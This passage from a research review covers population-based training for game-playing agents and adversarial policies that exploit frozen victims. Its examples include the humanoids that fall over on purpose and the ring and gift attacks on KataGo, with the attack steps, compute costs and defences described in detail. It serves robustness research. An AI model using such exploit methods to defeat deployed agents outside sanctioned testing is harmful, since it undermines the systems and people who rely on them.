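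If the hypothesis is right, a learner that starts near the top needs fewer opponents than one that starts from random play. Imitating human games and adding search to a network both raise the starting point, which might explain why some projects succeeded with simple self-play and others needed a league. But the theory cannot be used in practice to calculate how many opponents a real game requires, because finding the width of the widest layer means going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game.

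#### What the samples may have missed

All of this evidence comes from a sample of strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, and the sample held about a thousand. The sampling method may also have helped create the narrow top. Deep searches with different random seeds tend to agree on the good moves, so the strongest agents in a sample may resemble one another more than the strongest strategies in the full game do. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee uniform sampling.

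The learning experiment also made the search easy, because any agent in the sample could be chosen as the next policy. A real learner has to find its next policy by training and may fail. Balduzzi and colleagues compare the gap between a finite population and the full game to exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent has no information about actions it has never tried.

Such a sample would be unlikely to contain the attack on KataGo. Under the strict definition of layers, a cycle can't cross from one layer to another, so KataGo, its attacker, the amateurs who beat the attacker, and the professionals stronger than those amateurs but weaker than KataGo would all belong to a single layer. For Go, at least, the division into layers is therefore not useful, and the theorem about population size gives no practical reassurance.

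### Rewarding variety during training

Standard PSRO stops adding strategies once its population contains an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the rectified Nash response to keep the population growing after that point. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains further, but only against the members it beats or draws with. Rock, for example, trains against scissors and learns to beat scissors more decisively.

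Training agents on their weaknesses instead of their strengths reduces variety. Rock becomes more like scissors when it trains against paper, and paper becomes more like rock when it trains against scissors. The three agents grow more alike, and the gamescape shrinks.

The researchers compared the methods on two games about dividing resources. In their version of Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. In Differentiable Lotto, players place servers close to customers. With the same amount of training, the rectified method produced stronger populations than self-play, uniform weights or ordinary equilibrium weights. Self-play did worst when only its final agent counted, but when all its past versions counted as a population, it slightly beat the uniform and equilibrium methods in Blotto.

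This method produces specialists, because an agent never practises against the members of the population that beat it and so keeps its weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that if each agent has its own narrow exploit, the population can fill up with specialists whose skills do not carry over to other opponents.

Later methods keep the usual best response and add a bonus for being different. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* combines two such bonuses:

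- Response diversity compares results. The program measures how far the new policy's row of results is from the closest row that a mixture of existing policies could produce. Against rock, paper and scissors, W earns 1, 1 and −1/2, which add up to 1.5. The results of any mixture of the three add up to zero, so W would receive a large bonus.
- Behavioural diversity compares the situations that arise in a game and what the players do in them. Suppose two StarCraft policies have the same win rates, but one attacks early and the other builds a large army first. They have no response diversity relative to each other, but they differ in behaviour.

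### Why a higher diversity score can mislead

A population can become harder to exploit while its diversity score falls. Adding W to rock, paper and scissors lowers the loss of the least exploitable mixture from 0.2 per game to zero. But effective diversity falls from 0.33 to 0.24, because the new equilibrium leaves out paper and scissors beats W by only half a point.

Yao, Liu and colleagues prove a wider problem with methods that try to enlarge the gamescape in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, which is that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability. This is because the gamescape depends only on the opponents in the table, whereas exploitability depends on every opponent in the game.

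A small case in rock-paper-scissors shows both halves of the result. Suppose the opponents' population contains only rock, and the player's contains only paper, which earns 1 against it. There are two candidates for the next addition:

- Scissors earns −1 against rock. Adding it stretches the range of possible results from a single point at 1 to everything between −1 and 1. But the best mixture of paper and scissors still loses a third of a point per game to its best response.
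- A policy that plays each move a third of the time earns 0 against rock. Adding it stretches the range only from 0 to 1, but the population now contains a strategy that nobody can exploit.

A method that maximises the gamescape would choose scissors, which adds variety by losing. If the player then adds rock to paper and scissors, the range of results stays the same but exploitability falls to zero.

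Yao and colleagues suspect that the same incentive to lose is why an earlier method switched on its gamescape bonus only later in training. They also note that the rectified Nash response may stop changing without reaching an equilibrium.

Their alternative, Policy-Space Diversity PSRO, compares policies directly instead of comparing results. The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of the policies in a population. As with Anytime PSRO, enlarging this set can never make the population's best mixture more exploitable, so each new policy earns a bonus for its distance from the current hull:

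$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\,u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in H} \text{dist}(\pi, \pi')\Big].$$

Here $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the policy's payoff against the opponents' current mixture $\sigma$, $H$ is the policy hull, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The distance compares the two policies' action probabilities in the situations the new policy reaches during play. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary PSRO. Yao and colleagues prove that if the program solves this problem exactly in each round, the population contains an equilibrium of the full game once the hull stops growing.

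In Leduc hold'em, and in a table of results between 888 policies from AlphaStar's training, the method reached lower exploitability than the other versions of PSRO. In Goofspiel with eight cards, where the researchers couldn't compute exploitability exactly, they played the final agents against each other:

| Agent | Against standard PSRO | Against Pipeline PSRO | Against rectified Nash response |
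|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-Space Diversity PSRO | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| Rectified Nash response | 39% | 41% | – |

The rectified method, designed to add variety, lost to PSRO without any variety bonus. These win rates are averages against three or fewer opponents, so they don't measure worst-case strength. In a smaller version with five cards, the researchers could calculate exploitability, and their method again did better than the alternatives. In the larger games, they did not compare it with the method that combines behavioural and response diversity, because that method's code for those games was not available.

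The guarantee is weaker in practice because the program estimates the smallest distance by sampling mixtures from the hull, and reinforcement learning may miss the best policy. Yao and colleagues also give no rule for choosing $\lambda$, although a value above zero usually worked best. The bonus does not distinguish useful differences from useless ones. A poker policy that always folds is very different from a sensible one and would enlarge the hull, but it would hardly make the population less exploitable. The bonus also does not particularly steer training towards the strategies that people use.

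### Human games as a source of variety

Vinyals and colleagues brought human strategies into AlphaStar's training. They first trained a network for each race to predict a human player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined the networks on 16,000 games that very highly rated players had won. The resulting agents could build every unit in the game and varied their play from one game to the next.

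Reinforcement learning could still destroy this variety by settling on whatever won most often. To prevent this, the researchers penalized agents throughout training, more heavily the further their action probabilities moved from those of the imitation network in the same situation. They also gave main agents a summary, called $z$, of the strategy in a randomly chosen human game, and extra reward for following it. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings in order and recorded what else appeared during the game. Each type of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, so the agents also learned to play without it.

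The researchers measured what each use of human data added, in the same simplified setup as their league comparisons but with main agents only:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

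The agent trained without human data was rated below the game's easiest computer opponent, which scored 418. An agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained freely scored only 84 points higher than one that only imitated them. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning appeared when a penalty kept agents close to human play, probably because they otherwise lost much of what they had learned from people.

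These figures may overstate how much human data helps in general. The test opponents had also learned from human games, so an agent that had done the same had practised against similar play. The data cover only a few versions of the game, and they exclude the bottom 78% of players and any strategy invented later. When AlphaStar played people online, it was on a newer version with different balance.

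The penalty may also have a drawback, since it discourages strategies that people have not discovered. This is reasonable when preparing an agent for human opponents, because it needs practice against what people do more than against what they might never find. It is less suitable when preparing an agent for an attacker that another program has trained.

### Hand-made opponents and opponents written as code

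Developers can also write opponents by hand. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* trained against its league as well as seven flawed hand-written opponents in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc hold'em. Each of these opponents follows a fixed table of probabilities that exaggerates a familiar human style. In Leduc hold'em, the "maniac" raises 95% of the time, the "folder" folds 95% of the time, and the "calling station" never raises or folds.

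The agent could also look back at earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the flawed opponents it had trained against, while an agent trained only in a league won about 0.5. It did equally well against twelve flawed opponents it had not met in training, although these were variations and new combinations of the same styles. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell to about 0.5. The flawed opponents therefore seem to help mainly by teaching the agent to recognise a style and adjust to it.

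Adjusting to flawed opponents is a different benefit from being hard to exploit. The researchers played the agent against an equilibrium player, and it came close to breaking even. But an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how much a determined opponent could win. All but one of the flawed opponents kept to one strategy throughout a session, and the exception switched between two fixed styles every 50 hands. A person who noticed the agent adjusting could fake one style and then switch to another.

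Writing opponents by hand becomes impractical in larger games, and language models could do some of the work. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had a language model write both sides' strategies as programs for a simple chase game. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader is slower but can change direction freely. The model, GPT-4o, wrote 250 strategies for each side in every run, and the researchers compared four ways of using it:

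- The basic version keeps one strategy per side and asks the model to improve it after each match.
- The novelty version keeps a growing archive and asks only for strategies that differ from those already in it.
- The combined version adds new kinds of strategy to the archive, but if a program resembles an existing one, it keeps whichever of the two performs better.
- A control version asks the model for a new strategy without telling it how the last one performed.

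The archives contained methods from several areas of computer science, including tree search, genetic algorithms and programs that predict an opponent's next position. The version that used novelty alone covered many approaches but did poorly at producing good evaders. The combined version scored highest on a measure of both the variety and the quality of the strategies.

The advantage in playing strength was less clear. In a tournament between the best strategies from each version, only the combined version was strong on both sides, but the rating differences were not statistically significant. Even the control version produced good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest this is because textbooks and public code already describe many solutions to this kind of problem. If so, the model supplied variety that people had already written down, which is useful for covering human play in a well-documented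 game but less useful in a new one.

Their measure of variety also has a weakness. It compares numerical summaries of the programs' code, and programs with very different code can make the same moves.

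## How are opponents trained to beat one particular agent, and what have they found?

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained only to make one finished agent, the victim, lose. The training resembles that of a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that the victim is frozen and cannot fix any weakness the attacker finds. This is realistic because, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies*, developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it to avoid introducing new faults. Anyone who can play against a copy of such a system can therefore train against a victim that does not change.

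### Reading the result of an attack

The attacker updates only its own network, and its winnings set a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. In a game without draws, where the players draw lots for sides, an attacker that wins a share $w$ of its games earns $w - (1 - w)$ per game on average, so

$$\text{exploitability} \ge 2w - 1.$$

If a trained opponent wins 97.3% of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.946, where the maximum is 1. A win rate below 50% gives only a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

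The formula does not work when the two sides have different tasks, such as running and blocking, because nobody knows how often a perfect blocker should stop a perfect runner. Researchers can instead compare the attacker with the victim's training partner. If the runner and its partner were in equilibrium, no other blocker could do better against the runner than the partner does, so if an attacker does better, the pair never reached an equilibrium.

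A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, an attacker learns almost nothing if it loses every game, so the victim may still have an obvious weakness. Failure is more informative if the same method, with the same budget, has beaten a similar victim.

Poker researchers already had a measuring tool of this kind, local best response. It looks a few moves ahead, tracks which hidden cards the opponent could be holding, and uses simple rules of thumb to evaluate later positions. The results depend heavily on the choice of rules, which apply only to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rules with learning. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible continuations that uses knowledge of the victim's policy. They tested it on several kinds of agent in several games.

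### Simulated humanoids that fall over on purpose

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat the simulated humanoids and ants from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. These agents had trained in pairs for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. This made their training closer to fictitious play than to plain self-play, and it was supposed to make them robust.

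The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the training any victim had received. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. It could see what the victim did but had no access to the victim's network, and its only reward came at the end of each match. For each victim, the researchers trained five attackers from different random starting points and kept the best one.

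| Game | The victim's task | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a humanoid blocker | The attacker won 86% of games, and the victim's training partner won 47% |
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a humanoid goalkeeper | The attacker beat the median victim more often than any of the pre-trained goalkeepers did |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the other humanoid falls | The first victim fell over in 88% of games, and the attacker won 62% and 45% against two others |
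| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | The attacker did poorly |

In the first two games the attacker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted posture, and the victim stumbled or missed. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner fell without the attacker touching it. A fallen attacker would lose at once in sumo, so there it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first victim toppled over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, which differed from the first only in their random starting points, kneeling did worse than a pre-trained agent that wrestled normally.

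In the original sumo game, a match was a draw if a player fell before the opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an attacker could win without contact. The victims therefore had less reason to avoid these falls during training than the attack's scoring would have given them.

#### Blindfolding the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attackers really won by being seen. They made a "masked" copy of each victim, which always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's true position. The results in You Shall Not Pass were:

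| Runner | Training partner wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against an ordinary blocker but wins almost every game against the attacker. The attacker therefore beats a sighted runner because the runner's network responds to the attacker's strange posture with movements that make the runner fall, not because the attacker physically obstructs it.

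The opponent has to adopt a particular posture. The researchers also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all, neither of which looks like a trained blocker. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, presumably because the kickers often miss anyway. The victims could thus cope with most odd behaviour, and failed only against an opponent that had searched for the harmful kind.

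This also suggests why training against old versions of the opponent gave so little protection. The earliest versions of a humanoid cannot stand up, so the victims may well have met opponents lying on the ground, but those opponents were not searching for postures that disrupted the victim.

Gleave and colleagues add that training in pairs can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither agent gains from a small change to its policy. Their attacker starts from a random network, probably far from anything the victim's partner would try, so it can find a winning policy very different from the partner's. When they retrained the runner against this attacker and then trained a new attacker, the new one also won, this time by tripping the runner.

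#### Why the ants were harder to attack

The researchers suspected that victims become more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of what they observe. A humanoid attacker's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's input, and an ant's take up 15. The attacker's much lower win rate against ants fits this explanation, but the comparison involves only two bodies. Ants also stand on four legs, so they may be harder to knock off balance.

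In recordings from inside the victims' networks, the attackers produced activity very unlike that seen in normal matches, and slightly further from normal than the activity a randomly moving opponent produced. In the humanoid sumo game, however, unfamiliar but ordinary opponents produced activity about as unusual as the random opponent did, so unusual activity alone does not predict that a victim will fail.

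### The attack on KataGo

The humanoids were far from human ability, so their failures might have disappeared with better training. Go was a harder test. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. According to Wang and colleagues, this opponent won 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. The replica was not public, and nobody had tested it against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. The strength of their own target, KataGo, was not in doubt.

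In Go, one player has black stones and the other has white. They take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

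#### How the attacker learned

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. The attackers could run this network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone who downloads or buys a program has at least this much access to it.

The attacker's own small network started from random weights and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's usual training procedure in three ways.

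In self-play, a program plays both sides, so it learns from the moves of both. The attacker learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to play like KataGo.

The attacker also used a different kind of search, which predicts KataGo's moves with KataGo's own network. The attacker can therefore plan around a mistake that KataGo is going to make. An ordinary search chooses the opponent's moves in the same way as the searcher's own, so it predicts that a strong opponent will avoid a trap. The version of the attacker's search that needs less computation treats KataGo as if it played directly from its network. Another version also simulates KataGo's own search, which multiplies the computation by the number of positions that KataGo examines.

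The attacker started as a random network, which would have lost every game to the full program, so it trained against a series of increasingly strong victims. It first played an early version of KataGo and moved on to the next version whenever it won more than half its games. It then faced the newest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The attacker could learn even from lost games, because KataGo's training also teaches the network to predict other facts about the game, such as which player ends up owning each point.

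#### A first weakness in the rules for ending a game

Training the first attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, a setting in which KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are lost and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these games, every stone still on the board counts, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo dominated. KataGo could easily have captured these stones, but it passed instead. The attacker then passed and won on the count. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, while its network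 estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo pass like a human player, who would consider such a game won. Some observers suspected that those settings caused KataGo to pass. KataGo had also trained under these rules more often than under any other version. Still, the weakness was narrow, and the attack stopped working when KataGo examined 32 positions per move. With a hand-written rule that forbids passing when it could still cost KataGo the game, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the attacker.

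Wang and colleagues had also tried simple scripted attacks on the modified program: random moves, moves around the edge of the board, a spiral pattern, and mirroring the opponent's moves. The mirror strategy won very occasionally, and the others did no better. With only these failed attacks and one repaired bug to go on, someone might have concluded that KataGo was now safe.

#### The ring that KataGo does not see as in danger

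Wang and colleagues then ran the same training procedure against the modified KataGo. The new attacker found a different weakness, which has nothing to do with passing or with how the players count the score. Its method has four steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and KataGo's stones join up into a closed ring.
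3. The attacker gradually builds its own stones around the outside of the ring, so that the ring has enemy stones on both sides.
4. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it.

Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game, which it usually does because the ring is so large.

A human player would see the danger in step 3. The owner of the ring can connect it to safe stones or capture one of the groups that surround it. KataGo often has many moves in which to do this but plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

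Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake by comparing two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. Activity in KataGo's network was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th reacted very differently. This shows where the mistake arises, but not why. A plausible cause is that such rings rarely decided games in KataGo's self-play, so training seldom corrected the network's judgement of them.

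#### How much search helps

The main attacker examined only 600 positions per move, whatever KataGo did. Wang and colleagues measured these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
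| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

KataGo probably plays better than any human with as few as 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are less precise because they come from 50 games each, and the true figure in the last row could be from about 58% to 84%. Even at 58%, the attacker wins more often than it loses.

More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. An expert on the team found KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the attacker while using 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But the attacker adapted as it trained against victims that searched more. In the earlier games, KataGo's decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture on average. In games that the final attacker won against 10 million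 visits, it came about 8.4 moves before, which makes the danger harder to find by looking ahead. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with one million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker did best when it searched with 128 to 600 visits, and searching more did not help, so its advantage does not come from calculating further ahead than KataGo.

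#### What the attack cost

Training the final ring attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of KataGo's total of at least 15,881. Much of the attacker's training computation went to running KataGo with heavy search, and the attacker played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. A version trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation already won 65% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

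Both attacks beat KataGo without search in practically every game, so their win rates there give the same bound on its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how hard a weakness is to find, and this distinguishes the two. The ring weakness took about a hundred times as much computation to find and exploit at full strength as the passing weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had discovered either weakness in the years since KataGo's release in 2019, although many enthusiasts and professionals use the program to practise and to analyse games.

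#### A weak player with one strong trick

Wang and colleagues wanted to check that their attackers were not simply stronger Go players than KataGo, trained with less compute. A team member who is a novice at Go played both attackers and won every game. The researchers also put the ring attacker on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was rated around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

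These games put the attacker at something of a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its human opponents' moves. The researchers doubt that a better model of the humans would have changed the results much. An attack's success depends closely on its target, even among versions of KataGo. The ring attack on the newest network also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a very early one.

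The attack transferred weakly to other strong programs. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (about 6%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (about 4%), with both programs playing at a level that the best humans almost never beat. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other programs' replies. People who learned the ring strategy from its games beat several programs far more reliably, which suggests that the weakness is widely shared and that the low transfer rates come partly from the attacker's wrong predictions.

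### What the victims had practised against

None of these victims had trained with exploiters. The humanoids and ants had trained against randomly chosen old versions of one opponent, while KataGo and the AlphaZero replica had trained by self-play. The attacks are direct evidence about those two training methods. They do not show how a league or a PSRO population of similar size would have done. Wang and colleagues list both among the methods that might be more robust, though they take more computation.

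Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo is equivalent to one round of PSRO with KataGo as the whole population. The attacker found the ring strategy using almost the same learning algorithm as KataGo, with a smaller network and a fraction of the computation, so the strategy was within reach of reinforcement learning all along. Self-play did not find it because each version is rewarded for beating a copy of itself, and a version with the same blind spot as its copy rarely builds such a trap.

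This makes exploiters look promising, since they are meant to search for this kind of strategy. But a short search might not have been enough. The ring attacker needed training against a long series of increasingly strong victims, and Wang and colleagues found it only after blocking an easier way to win.

### Exploiters in games that are not zero-sum

Attackers are usually trained to make the victim lose, which in a zero-sum game is the same as winning. In a cooperative game, the players win or lose together, so an attacker with this goal learns to ruin the game for both.

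*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a game like the following to define self-sabotage, which is behaviour that works against the agent's own interest in the game. Two partners each choose the left or the right button, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The second partner also has a third button, which makes both lose 1 whatever the first partner does. An attacker in the second role will always press the third button. The victim learns nothing from this, because nothing it could have chosen would have helped.

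Their remedy restricts the attacker to policies that are a best response to at least one partner it could have. Pressing the third button is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. If the victim always chooses left, the attacker may still choose right, because right is the best response to a partner who chooses right. The victim can learn from this loss, and its safest policy is to choose left and right equally often, which earns 0.5 on average against any partner the rule allows. In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because an opponent that minimises the victim's score is already playing a best response to the victim.

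The training method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the rule with an additional agent called a manipulator. The attacker trains only to score well with the manipulator as its partner, so it gains nothing by spoiling the game. The manipulator plays in a way meant to teach the attacker habits that will clash with the victim's. It does this by calculating how its own behaviour will change the attacker's next learning steps. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the attacker.

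Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for the dishes they serve. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the attacker. The victim relied on both cooks moving round the kitchen clockwise, and the attacker moved anticlockwise. Either direction is sensible, and a human partner could easily go anticlockwise too.

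In a second experiment, two agents that could not see each other's position collected red or green coins and scored when they met with matching colours. A self-play victim averaged 0.98 in training. An ordinary attacker reduced this to zero by never collecting a coin. An attacker under the new rule left it at 0.96, but a variant exposed a weakness by looking for partners with whom some other policy does well and the victim does badly. It reduced the victim's score to 0.16.

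The method is not proven to always produce a policy that satisfies the rule, and it needs large batches of games because its estimates are noisy. Lauffer and colleagues took about three times as long to train a varied population with it as they did without manipulators.

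## Does training against exploiters protect an agent from new ones?

After Gleave and colleagues retrained their simulated runner against its attacker, a new attacker beat it. The retrained runner also did worse against its original, ordinary opponent. One exploiter may have been too few, because a runner that practises against a single attacker may learn to handle only that attacker, while many different attackers might force it to learn something more general. Leagues and PSRO both rely on this idea.

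A fair test requires the developers to finish the defence and freeze the agent before anyone trains a new opponent against it. Good results against the exploiters used in training show only that the agent has learned to counter those exploiters.

### Many opponents in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran this test in two simple games:

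- In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and try to hit each other with a beam. Each hit earns the shooter a point and costs the other player one.
- In Simple Push, two landmarks stand on an open field, and one of them is the real target. Only the defender knows which. The other player, the aggressor, scores by staying close to the target while the defender is far from it.

The main agent, the one being protected, trained against a population of opponents whose only goal was to beat it. These opponents had the same network design and reward, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the opponents learning while the main agent was frozen and the main agent learning against all the frozen opponents. In a league, these opponents would count as main exploiters that never restart.

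Every agent trained for 25 million steps, so a population of $n$ opponents took $n+1$ times as much training as self-play. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. They measured robustness by how many steps an attacker needed before it outscored the main agent. Each setting had five main agents, and they trained three attackers against each one.

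#### Laser Tag

Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat self-play victims, less than 60% of the steps used to train the victims. Some of these victims were much harder to beat than others, although they differed only in their random starting points.

Attackers generally needed longer to exploit agents trained against larger populations. Czempin and Gleave tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, and an attacker needed almost twice as many steps against an agent trained with 80 as against one trained by self-play. The results were noisy, and each increase in population size helped less than the one before.

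Slowing an attacker down this way takes a lot of training. With 80 opponents, the defender's side trained for about 2 billion steps in total, 81 times as many as self-play. The training the attacker needed rose from under 15 million steps to under 30 million, about 1.5% of the defender's total.

After longer attacks, self-play looked like the more robust method. Attackers that kept training against population-trained victims went on to beat them on average, but attackers of self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against a self-play victim is less stable. A real attacker can stop training and keep its best version, so the number of steps to its first success is probably a more useful measure than its final performance.

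#### Simple Push

In the ordinary version of Simple Push, the attackers never outperformed the victims' training partners. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other messages that have no effect on the game. The best policy ignores these messages, but they give the attacker control over more of what the victim's network receives. The attack worked with 50 or 100 possible messages and failed with 10. This fits the suspicion, from the earlier experiments with humanoids and ants, that victims become more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of their input.

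With 50 messages, an attacker in the defender's role scored almost twice as much against a self-play victim as the victim's training partner had. Training against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and training against 4, 8 or 16 made victims about equally robust. An attacker needed at least as much training as its victim to gain any advantage, and even with twice as much, its advantage was small.

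Czempin and Gleave think the two games differ because Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the number of opponents needed depends more on how many ways there are to play a game than on how much each player sees. This agrees with the spinning-top theory. In a large game, each opponent would also take longer to train.

#### How far the result reaches

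The new attackers used the same learning algorithm as the training opponents. Czempin and Gleave expected this to help the defence, because an attacker that learns in a similar way is likely to end up playing much like an opponent the victim has already met. The shared algorithm also limits the result, because training opponents that differ only by chance may cover the strategies this algorithm tends to find and miss what a person or a different algorithm would try. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that other attacks might still beat their hardened agents.

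They also argue that the extra computation is often acceptable. A developer who offers an agent only through an online service can limit how many games an attacker plays against it. Developers usually have more computing power than a casual attacker, and once self-play has converged, more self-play is a poor use of that power. They don't expect the method to stop an attacker with the resources of a state.

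### KataGo's training on ring positions

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to protect a Go program from the ring attack: KataGo's own training on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The paper regards Go as a favourable case for defence because KataGo plays far better than any human, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and in a zero-sum game there is no basic conflict between playing well in general and playing well against an attacker. The weakness was also known in advance, and a novice can easily learn to defend against it.

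In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Go players online found further versions of the ring, and Wu added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The networks trained on these games defended well against the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker, meaning that they continued its training, against a defended network. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the fine-tuning used 8% as much compute as the defence. The 92% presumably comes from games with fairly little search, because the attackers won less often at high visits. The longer version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), gives these results:

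| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker the new one started from. The May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues, who had already fine-tuned their attacker once.

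#### A different weakness

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives the attacker two stones for no reason, in a place where it would normally take one stone back. The attacker arranges the board so that Go's rule against repeating an earlier position blocks the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

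Tseng and colleagues found this weakness after starting training from an early version of the original attacker. They used a version saved before it had learned the ring strategy so that the new attacker would explore more. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness had probably existed for some time. The ring training did not fix it. Letting KataGo search more weakened this attack more than it weakened the ring attacks.

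#### Another repair and another attack

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The ring repair took effect faster than the original repair, which had needed several hundred million training steps.

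Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the May 2023 ring attacker against the May 2024 network. The fine-tuned attacker captures a larger, more elongated ring, and it won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The researchers stopped while the win rate was still rising, because games against KataGo with that much search had come to require a lot of compute. The same attacker also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network with the same amount of search, while the attacker trained specifically against that network won 27%.

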